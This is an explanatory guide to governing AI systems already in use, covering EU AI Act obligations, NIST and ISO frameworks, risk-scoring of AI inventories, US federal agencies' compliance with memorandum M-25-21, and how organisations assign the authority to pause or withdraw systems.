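# Applying AI safety and ethics practices to systems already in use

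## What the work is and what obliges organisations to do it

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to answer customers, score applications for loans and benefits, flag patients who may be getting worse, and write software. Applying safety and ethics practices to these systems means finding out what each one does, who it could harm and how, and then changing, monitoring or stopping it. Most of these practices existed before the systems did. Some are required by law, most extensively in the European Union, and organisations decide for themselves whether to adopt the rest.

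### The basic terms

An energy supplier's website might have an assistant that answers questions about bills, refunds and power cuts. A language model writes the replies, but the model is only one part of what needs checking. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as an AI system under EU law. A deployed system is broader still. It is the model together with its data, software, settings and users, at least partly in operation. For the supplier, this includes the tariff documents behind the answers, the link to customer accounts and the people who use the chat window, and a fault can occur in any of these.

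A provider is an organisation that develops and supplies an AI system or model, and a deployer is one that uses the system in its own work. The energy assistant may involve three companies: an AI developer (a company that trains general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google), a software firm that built the assistant on that developer's model, and the energy supplier that put it on its website. The first two are providers and the third is a deployer.

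One company can also be both provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, illustrate the roles with several chatbot cases. An organisation that builds a chatbot in-house and launches it under its own name is a provider, even if it never sells the chatbot. A company that modifies somebody else's system, for example with new training data, and launches the result under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. An organisation can be a deployer without having technical control of the system, as long as it decides what to use the system for and how. A supplier that says its vendor handles all the obligations may therefore be wrong about its own legal position.

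Now suppose the supplier shortens its refund window from 90 days to 60, but one of the documents the assistant uses still says 90. The outdated document is a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. It harms nobody until a customer asks about refunds, believes the answer and applies on day 75. The lost refund is the harm. Harm covers injury, loss or unfair treatment suffered by a person, group or organisation.

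Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page is almost the same. If 2,000 customers a month ask about refunds, one in fifty gets the old deadline, and a quarter of those lose £60 as a result, then ten people a month lose £600 between them. A control is a technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a rule that passes every refund question to a member of staff. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the control in place. If the staff catch eight of the ten cases, the residual risk is two customers losing £120 between them each month.

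Multiplying likelihood by severity is convenient, but it gives ten losses of £60 the same score as one loss of £600. It also scores a loss to a wealthy household the same as an equal loss to one that was counting on the refund to pay the next bill.

### Safety and ethics

Safety work tries to prevent harm from failure or misuse. Ethics work deals with fairness, rights, consent and who bears the burdens, which remain open questions even when a system works as its designers intended.

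The energy supplier's assistant raises both safety and ethical problems. If a customer writes that the kitchen smells of gas and the assistant replies with advice about the bill, that is a safety failure. If the supplier closes its phone line to save money because the assistant handles most questions well, nothing has malfunctioned, but customers who cannot use a chat window lose the phone service they need. Sometimes a control for one problem creates the other. The supplier could have the assistant scan conversations for signs that someone at home depends on electrical medical equipment, so that engineers would be less likely to cut off power to a ventilator. But the assistant would then be inferring people's health, without their consent, from chats they thought were about money. A team that looked only at safety would probably approve the scan, while one that looked only at consent might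 refuse it without learning of the risk to people on ventilators.

The boundary between safety and ethics is partly a matter of convention. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, guidance for the British public sector, treats safety as one of six ethical principles, alongside sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. Engineers can instead place ethics within safety by counting unfair treatment as a kind of harm. The second approach has a practical advantage because a single assessment can cover both sets of concerns, and the same people see where they conflict.

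### Starting with a system that already runs

The Alan Turing Institute divides the life of an AI project into twelve stages, from planning to updating or removal. Use and monitoring is the eleventh. An organisation that begins safety and ethics work on a running system has already been through the first ten stages and may have no record of them. Staff at the energy supplier may not remember why it chose this model, what tests the model passed, or who wrote its instructions on when to hand a customer to a human.

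Working on a system already in use does have an advantage. A designer has to guess what customers will ask, while the supplier can read what they asked last month and compare the answers with later complaints and refunds. But these records miss some wrong answers, because a customer who believed one often doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

The harder problem is that organisations come to depend on a system. After the assistant has worked for a year, the supplier may have let half its call-centre staff go, and switching the assistant off would leave some customers with nobody to talk to. Anyone deciding whether to stop a system has to weigh the harm that could cause against the harm of letting it run. EU lawmakers made a similar calculation, and the European Commission's *Recital 177* page lists continuity of use among the reasons for sparing existing systems from the new rules.

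### Where the practices came from

During the twentieth century, engineers of weapons, aircraft and chemical plants worked out how to list hazards before an accident happens and attach a control to each. The terms "hazard" and "residual risk" come from their work. Banks developed a similar practice for the statistical models they use to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that called on banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers challenge those models, and keep comparing predictions with outcomes. This guidance is probably the closest predecessor of the work on deployed AI, because it dealt from the start with models in daily use.

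Research ethics review developed in response to abuse. In the Tuskegee study, US public health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades and deceived them about it. The scandal led to a 1974 law requiring review boards for federally funded research on people. Informed consent and committees that can refuse permission come from this tradition. Software operations teams added everyday practices: alerts, gradual releases, a quick return to the previous version, and written reviews after an outage that look for causes before assigning blame.

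The inherited practices do not fit perfectly. A valve fails in a handful of known ways, but a language model can be wrong in any sentence it produces. Unlike research participants, who sign a consent form, the energy supplier's customers have usually agreed to nothing more specific than the terms of service.

### What the law requires

Consumer, data-protection and discrimination laws generally bind a company whether a person or a program does the work. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal relied on no AI statute when it ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

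The most extensive AI-specific duties are in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts systems into four classes: banned, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and everything else. The European Commission cites an estimate, made when the Act was proposed, that 85% of systems fall in the last class, which carries no requirements. That estimate predates the spread of general-purpose chatbots, so the share is probably lower now.

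The energy assistant belongs in the transparency class. Since 2 August 2026 its provider has had to design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Older chatbots got no grace period, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers and deployers in every class must also take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, though lawmakers softened this duty in 2026 and no longer expect them to guarantee a level of knowledge.

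The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. One covers uses in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement. The other covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, which are listed in Annex I. Providers must have a risk management system, sound data, logging, human oversight and instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' duties. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend the system and tell the provider and the regulator. They must report a serious incident immediately,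 to the provider first. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, and anyone subject to a decision that an Annex III system makes or supports has a right to know that the system is being used.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The new dates are as follows.

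| Rule | Start date | Effect on systems already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for sexual images of real people without consent and for child sexual abuse material | Full effect |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Full effect, no grace period |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Full effect from 2 December 2026 |
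| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | As for Annex III or Annex I | Compliance by 2 August 2030, even without a change |

For anyone who already runs a high-risk system, obligations under the Act depend largely on whether the system undergoes a "significant change". The European Commission's text of Recital 177 equates this with "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the formal check against the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A new operating system or software architecture may qualify, according to the examples on the European Commission's *Recital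 128* page. But a system that predates the rules never had a conformity assessment under them, so it has no list of planned changes against which to compare a new change. Operators of chat assistants regularly replace a language model with its successor, and neither the definition nor the examples settle whether that counts. A cautious operator would assume that it does and start keeping a dated record of every change.

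The exemption also covers some units sold after the deadline. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design stays the same. A firm that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 has to meet them. The exemption prevents a sudden shutdown of working systems, but it also gives operators a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when a redesign would make it safer.

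Public authorities get a longer deadline but no permanent exemption. The regulation gives them until 2 August 2030, and the duty covers only high-risk systems. Secondary sources are unreliable on this point. The European Commission's own answers still give 31 December 2030, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, extends the duty to AI systems of any type. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), warns clients against treating the postponement as a reason to wait, since the underlying duties have not changed and the documentation and governance take a long time to build. The warning is sound, although law firms sell help with this work.

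### Voluntary frameworks

The best-known American framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is meant for organisations of any size and sector. It groups the work under four headings: Govern (policies, responsibilities and culture), Map (what the system is for and whom it affects), Measure (analysing and tracking the risks) and Manage (deciding which risks to act on and doing so). The framework is voluntary, but the US government gave its own agencies until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to their high-impact systems.

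NIST is replacing version 1.0. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence". The draft keeps the four headings. An organisation that relies on the framework for its ethics work should check what the final text leaves out.

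ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires a management system: a policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, and correction of any problems the audits find. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The standard is voluntary, but a customer can make certification a condition of a contract, which makes it effectively mandatory for any organisation that wants the contract. The certificate is much stronger evidence that an organisation has a process than that a particular assistant gives correct answers about refunds.

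### The order of the tasks

The organisation first lists its AI systems and sorts them by risk. For each system, it names someone with the authority to stop it. That person arranges a risk assessment, has the system tested where people use it, and adds controls. A review then decides whether the system may continue, must change or must stop. The organisation monitors the system until the next review, and after an incident it reassesses the system or takes it out of service. If a system is plainly hurting people, the organisation should deal with it immediately, ahead of the others.

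## Listing the AI systems in use and sorting them by risk

### Finding the systems

In most organisations, nobody knows about every AI system in use. The purchasing department knows what it paid for and the IT department knows what connects to the network, but perhaps only a team leader knows that two colleagues paste customer letters into a free chatbot. An inventory, which lists each of the organisation's AI systems with its owner, purpose and risk level, therefore has to draw on several sources.

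Purchasing records are the easiest place to start. Contracts, renewals and expense claims show what the organisation bought as AI and which subscriptions staff put on a company card. Someone then has to check these records against the list of AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had 126 active uses of AI in its inventory in June 2025. The audit also found that the inventory omitted several AI-enabled tools, which IRS officials said they had under contract to help build criminal cases.

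Network logs show which outside AI services staff connect to. *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated*, a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), recommended that the IRS search its traffic logs for outside generative AI sites and restrict access to them to keep staff from revealing confidential information. Logs usually record the visit but not what the person pasted. They also miss activity on personal phones, where some of the use may move once IT blocks the sites.

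A staff survey can fill part of that gap if people have no reason to lie. Listing tasks and letting staff tick the ones they give to software works better than asking "Do you use AI?", since many people don't think of meeting transcripts as AI. The organisation should promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports a tool by a certain date. It should also offer an approved replacement where the tool is useful, because people won't report a chatbot that saves them an hour a day if they expect to lose it.

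Suppliers also switch on AI features in software that the organisation already has. A helpdesk program bought in 2021 might gain automatic replies in a routine update, without a new contract or a new address in the logs. To catch such changes, the administrator of each major product has to read its release notes and settings pages. New contracts can also require the supplier to give notice of new AI features.

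Unapproved agents are harder to find than unapproved chatbots. An agent often works through its creator's login, so the records show that employee, rather than the agent, opening files and sending emails. IT staff can look for access keys that let one program call another, apps with permission to read a mailbox, scheduled jobs, accounts active at 3 a.m., and bills from AI developers. They should assign an owner to each agent as soon as they find it. If nobody can explain what an agent has access to, they should suspend that access until somebody can.

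### What goes in an entry

Suppose the energy supplier buys 300 licences for a general-purpose chatbot. The marketing team uses it to draft leaflets, the personnel team to summarise job applications, and the complaints team to choose which letters to answer first. The supplier needs three entries in its list for this one product, because the risks of each use have little in common. US federal agencies list their AI in roughly this way. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines a "use case" as the specific scenario in which an agency uses AI. Agencies may report twenty common uses collectively, including drafting documents, transcribing meetings and generating code, but a high-impact use always needs its own entry.

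A sensible rule is to open a new entry whenever the purpose, the people affected or the actions the system can take are different. But splitting entries too finely can hide risk. If one model extracts facts from a complaint, another scores it and a third places it in a queue, each can look harmless in its own entry, although together they determine who gets help first. A single entry should cover all the steps that lead to that decision.

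The total number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI an organisation uses. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman said the increase came mainly from a change in what the agency reported, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article from FedScoop, a news site that covers US government technology.

The table shows a workable set of fields, filled in for a hypothetical tool that tidies the energy supplier's register of homes with electrical medical equipment.

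| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Name and owner | Register clean-up tool; head of customer support |
| Purpose | Find homes that no longer need to be on the register |
| People affected | About 400 households a month |
| Output and who acts on it | A list of suggested removals, which a clerk approves |
| Components | Supplier, model version and data sources |
| Access | Can read the register and billing records; cannot edit them |
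| Status and dates | In use since March 2025, with dates of the last change and next review |
| Risk level and reason | High: a wrong removal could lead to a power cut at a home with a ventilator |

OMB's form has 23 general fields and nine more for high-impact uses in full deployment. It includes a contact email address, but no field for the person who can stop the system or for the other systems it can reach, which is a serious omission for agents. Agencies may leave even a good form half empty. GAO found that over a quarter of the IRS's entries had no information on how the use would benefit the agency. Schneier, in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, complains that the descriptions in federal inventories are typically just a sentence.

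### Setting the risk level

An organisation can do most of the sorting by asking four questions about each system. Who is affected, and how many are there? Can the organisation reverse the effect? Does a person make the decision, and does that person look at anything besides the AI's output? Can the system take actions, or does it only produce text?

Many organisations score such questions with points. Suppose the energy supplier gives each question 0 to 3 points. For people affected, a system scores 0 if it affects only staff and 3 if it affects more than 100,000 customers. For reversibility, it scores 0 if staff can undo a mistake within a day, 1 if a later payment can correct it, and 3 if nothing can. For human decision-making, it scores 1 if somebody approves each output and 3 if nobody checks. For power to act, it scores 0 if it only writes text and 3 if it moves money. A total of 0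 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 8 is medium and 9 or more is high.

The alternative is a set of fixed triggers, any one of which makes a system high-risk. Suppose the supplier uses three:

- an error could injure someone
- the output affects access to a job, a home, credit or an essential service
- the system can spend money or change records without approval

| System | People | Reversibility | Human decision | Power to act | Total | Triggers |
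|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-notes tool | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 (low) | None |
| Website assistant | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 (medium) | Injury |
| Agent that pays refunds of up to £200 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 (high) | Spends money |
| Register clean-up tool | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 (low) | Injury; essential service |

The register tool is rated low-risk when points are added up. Yet if it wrongly suggests removing a home where someone still uses a ventilator, engineers may cut the power there for planned work without a warning call. The tool gets the maximum score for irreversibility, but the small number of households, the clerk's approval and the tool's lack of editing access lower its total. The clerk may not be much protection if the job is to approve 400 names from a screen that shows little else. Adding up points lets mild answers cancel out a grave one, whereas with a trigger, the grave answer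 counts regardless of the others.

The assistant's score has a different weakness, which is that the scorer was thinking about lost refunds when giving it 1 for reversibility. A scorer who remembered that customers sometimes write in about a smell of gas would give it 3, making the overall score 9, which is high.

Triggers have a drawback too, since they put three of the four systems in the top class without ranking them. If the supplier has only one person to carry out assessments, that person should start with the register tool, which the points score ranks third. Ordering the high-risk systems by the worst plausible harm, then by the number of people exposed to it, works better here than ordering them by total points. Whether a trigger applies also depends on how its wording is interpreted, and often the team that would have to do the extra work decides that.

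### The US federal deadline

The US government has tried this on a large scale. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from OMB's director, gave agencies a year to bring their high-impact uses of AI under control. A use is high-impact if an agency treats the AI's output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that legally binds people or significantly affects such things as civil rights, access to credit or employment, and health and safety. The memorandum lists fifteen categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, fraud detection in government services, and hiring. An official can overturn the presumption by submitting written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer.

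High-impact uses need seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment, with a plan to reduce the risks
- an impact assessment, including an independent review and the signature of the person who accepts the risk
- continuing monitoring for poor performance and harm
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
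- a way for users and the public to give feedback

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document these practices or safely discontinue the AI function. Limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The practices don't apply to intelligence agencies, and the memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

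FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs completed the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that assist reviews of colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor told FedScoop it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. NASA gave a similar assurance about its one high-impact use, but its own inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were unfinished and the independent review had not been done.

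The Department of Energy had two deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the related Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and relabelled both as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system, and its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither replied nor published an updated inventory. Transportation's silence is odd because it had described one of the more elaborate procedures in FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, with a special review committee and a dedicated tracking system.

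Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which has the widest count, found 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 at 41 agencies. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in deployment lacked some of the required risk information. The figures come from the 2025 inventories, which agencies began publishing in January, so they probably miss many of the April corrections.

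In July, Homeland Security filled in most of the missing risk sections in its AI inventory, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. It also retired "Hurricane Score", which immigration officers had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond, though it is unclear whether the deadline prompted this. The update revealed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed.

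Completed fields are weak evidence that safeguards work. Seven of the nine risk fields are multiple choice, and each agency supplies its own answers. Bracken (2026) reported in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that outside auditors found testing documents for only one of five IRS use cases, although staff said they had checked the data. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency had hundreds of uses of AI, some of which had no risk assessment yet.

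### Corrections and escapes

Some downgrades are corrections. An office assistant that drafts emails and searches files is not normally the basis for decisions about people, so Energy's first label for Copilot was probably too cautious. The new label is right only as long as nobody uses Copilot to screen job applicants. That use would need a separate entry.

Other cases depend on details that outsiders can't see. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, Health and Human Services (HHS) listed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, while Veterans Affairs listed 59% of its uses that way. In 2024, HHS had a tool that recommended which reports about the safety of migrant children staff should read first. A very similar tool in its 2025 inventory only extracts data from the reports and checks that they are complete. A lower risk level may be right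 if HHS removed the ranking, but the risk to children is much the same if the extracted data still determine which report a caseworker opens first.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained it for the first time. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. They may have been avoiding the label, but the test had also changed. Brookings describes the 2024 version as covering uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and a narrower test would produce downgrades even if every official applied it honestly.

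The "principal basis" wording is the weak point. In the consolidated 2025 inventory, agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then determined that they were not, FedScoop reported. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told the site that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would be harder to evade, though it would also cover many more minor systems. Homeland Security, for example, classed ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that supplies leads, as not high-impact, saying its outputs are "limited to normalized address data", FedScoop reported. But an address can determine which house officers visit.

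The clearest warning sign is a downgrade without a reason. In July, Customs and Border Protection lowered the risk classification of a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no justification and deleted the safeguard information it had previously entered. Vought's memo requires a public summary and justification for each such determination, as far as the law allows. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the practices, and also removed its safeguard fields. An organisation can guard against both kinds of change by requiring a written reason based on a specific fact about how people use the system, a signature from someone outside the team that runs it, and a permanent copy of the old entry.

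The Small Business Administration had trouble both listing its AI systems and sorting them by risk. It published its first inventory in March 2026, and officials told GAO that they could not determine why earlier ones had never appeared, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general found a pilot missing from the inventory. The pilot, listed in contracting documents as a $300,000 deal with Palantir, was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers argued that it was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and has the better case, since fraud detection in government services is on the memo's list of high-impact uses. Pilot status might have excused the agency from the minimum practices, but OMB still requires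 agencies to include pilots in their inventories. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including new procedures for collecting AI uses and identifying the high-impact ones.

### The dispute over hiring tools

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, including résumé screening and summaries of candidates (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). The exemption applies only if the deciding official independently reviews the application itself and justifies the decision from it. If officials simply approve the AI's output, agencies must treat the use as high-impact. The advice gives OPM's view and does not override M-25-21.

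OPM issued the memo because federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, and agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards.

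OPM's conditions are stricter than its headline advice. If an official reads only the AI summaries, the use falls back under the rules, but reading every application in full saves little time. Summaries that cite the source documents may still make the exemption useful by speeding up the reading. The exemption is weakest for scoring and ranking, where the official may review how the AI reached a score "in summary form". An agency that relies on the exemption could test it in a trial with no real applicants, by putting deliberate errors into a sample of AI summaries and counting how many the officials catch.

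## Deciding who is responsible and who can stop a system

### Legal responsibility

A high-risk rating protects people only if someone has the authority to act on it. For customers and courts, the responsible party is usually the organisation that runs the system, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that blaming the software does little to help. In November 2022, a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. The passenger flew and then applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

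The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

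The sum was small and the decision does not bind other courts. But the tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation, a long-established ground for claims in common-law countries. The energy supplier should therefore expect a similar result if its assistant gives a customer the old refund deadline. A contract may let the supplier recover the money from the firm that built the assistant, but the customer can still claim against the supplier.

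The tribunal did not have to decide who at the airline should have caught the error. Where EU law requires human oversight of a high-risk system, the deployer still has to choose who will oversee it and decide what they may do.

### What it takes to stop a system

The inventory entry for the energy supplier's register tool lists the head of customer support as its owner. To stop the tool, the owner also needs permission to act without waiting for a meeting, access to a working switch, and another way to do the job while the tool is off. If a system runs at night, someone with the same permission, access and backup needs to be available then.

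An owner who is authorized to stop a system may still have little real power to do so. If a sales director can reverse the decision with a phone call, the owner will learn to ask the sales director first. The amount of disruption that stopping the system would cause matters just as much.

Suppose the supplier's refund agent handles 120 refunds a day, and one morning a shift supervisor notices two that look too large. If the supervisor pauses the agent, staff must process the refunds by hand. At ten minutes each, that takes 20 hours and costs £400 a day. If the agent is faulty and overpays one customer in ten by £100, leaving it on costs £1,200 a day. Pausing it for a day to find out is therefore cheaper if the chance of a fault is above one in three.

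But if customer support pays the £400 and the finance department covers the overpayments, the supervisor's team loses money by pausing, however likely the fault is. Charging the cost of a pause to a central budget removes this incentive to keep the system running. The one-in-three threshold is also based only on money. An error in the register tool could cut off the power to somebody's ventilator, so a supervisor should pause that tool on a much weaker suspicion.

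### Owners and specialists close to the system

The simplest arrangement is to name one owner. The head of customer support, for example, sees the complaints, knows which customers the agent confuses, and can pause it in minutes. Everyone else knows whom to call. But the same person may have asked for the agent and promised savings from it. The owner's manager can also overrule a pause, perhaps in an unrecorded conversation, and the owner's department pays for the delay unless the organisation arranges otherwise.

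Some companies also place specialists, such as fairness testers or safety engineers, in their product teams. These specialists hear about a change before it goes live, when it is still easy to alter. They usually can't stop anything, though. The product manager who sets their priorities can overrule them, and any delay they cause makes it harder for their colleagues to meet a release date.

This arrangement seems to work best when the specialist's requests also help the team. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, describe a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. They reduced the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act to 14 requirements, and the developers worked out how to meet them in a workshop. The developers prioritized requirements that served users or their own work, and regarded those meant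 for outside verification as box-ticking.

The study covers one small company whose products were not high-risk, and one author had helped build the arrangements it examines. The workshop was about how to meet requirements, and a team will agree on that more easily than on withdrawing a product it wants to sell.

### Committees, risk departments and boards

A central committee brings together people from law, security, operations and other departments, and it can apply the same standard to every system. Its members don't depend on the savings from any one product. If its charter says so, it can refuse to let a system continue, and normally only the chief executive or the board can overrule it. But a committee that meets monthly can't respond in time if an agent starts overpaying customers between meetings. Waiting for its decisions also delays product teams, which gives them a reason to describe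 their systems as low-risk and stay off its agenda.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, reports that algorithm review boards are relatively rare, and that those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process.

In a large group of companies, headquarters may also lack control over the systems its businesses run. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH, describes a multinational with more than 50 business units. The company had a charter of AI principles that formally applied to every unit, but was still developing central checks on compliance. Adoption varied widely and depended heavily on personal relationships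 and local enthusiasts. High-risk projects often had no single escalation path (an agreed sequence of people to whom staff can take a concern). Units sometimes dealt with incidents themselves without sharing what they had learned.

The researchers recommend three layers: minimum standards for the whole group, central tools and advice, and local responsibility for applying them. They also advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control". That is sensible for routine work, because a central board that examined every system in 50 businesses would become a bottleneck. But it is poor advice for the rare case in which a unit wants to keep running a system that headquarters considers dangerous, because headquarters then needs the power to order it to stop. The study can't show whether the layered design would reduce harm, because the researchers relied on interviews and documents and had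 no access to code or system-level data.

Banks offer another model, in which a risk department challenges the business and an audit department checks whether both are doing their jobs. The head of risk can have the power to stop a system, subject to the chief executive. Auditors should report a failing system to the board but not decide whether to stop it, because they would later have to audit their own decision. This separation protects staff from pressure to meet a product's targets, but it biases them toward caution, because a risk officer may lose their job for approving a harmful system but faces no penalty for blocking a useful one. Excessive caution is easier to see when each decision has a deadline and written reasons that compare the harms of stopping the system with those of continuing it.

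A board committee can overrule the chief executive and answers only to the full board. However, it meets too rarely to handle a fault and depends on managers for most of its information. It is best suited to settling disputes between the business and the risk department, and to reviewing every case in which an executive reversed a decision to stop a system. Because the company as a whole bears the cost of any delay, directors may be tempted to put revenue first.

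When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, they obtained 20 concessions from it. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. On paper, this unusual rule means that lost sales are no reason to keep an unsafe model running. In practice, its effect depends largely on which decisions the directors treat as matters of safety.

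### Decision rights for one system

These structures can work together if each decision has one clear place. The table gives a possible division for the supplier's refund agent.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who pays for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Any shift supervisor, or the engineer on call | Nobody that day | Central budget |
| Restart it | Head of customer support and head of risk together | Chief executive, in writing | Central budget for five days, then customer support |
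| Raise the £200 refund limit | Head of risk, at the owner's request | Chief executive, in writing | Customer support |
| Suspend a control for up to 30 days | Head of risk and head of legal together | Chief executive can only cancel the suspension | Customer support |
| Withdraw the agent for good | Chief operating officer, after a review | Board | Central budget |

One person can pause the agent, but two people must approve restarting it. A mistaken pause costs £400 a day, whereas a mistaken restart brings back the fault and makes it harder to persuade anyone to pause the agent again. The five-day limit gives customer support a reason to have the fault fixed, and requiring the head of risk's signature prevents the department from restarting the agent just to save money.

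The supplier's budget doesn't cover what customers lose during a pause. A customer may be waiting for £150 to pay the rent, so staff should handle urgent refunds first while the agent is off. Each person in the table also needs a deputy. The supplier should record every pause and reversal, and the board committee should read the record. If nobody has paused any system in two years, it is more likely that staff don't believe they are allowed to than that the systems are unusually reliable.

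### Waivers

A waiver lets an organisation run a system without meeting one of its own rules. Organisations need some way to grant one. Suppose the supplier requires a member of staff to approve every refund over £50, and a storm cuts off 40,000 homes. If the staff who approve refunds also answer calls about fallen power lines, suspending the rule for a day could make customers safer. Without a legitimate way to suspend it, staff would probably break the rule and leave no record.

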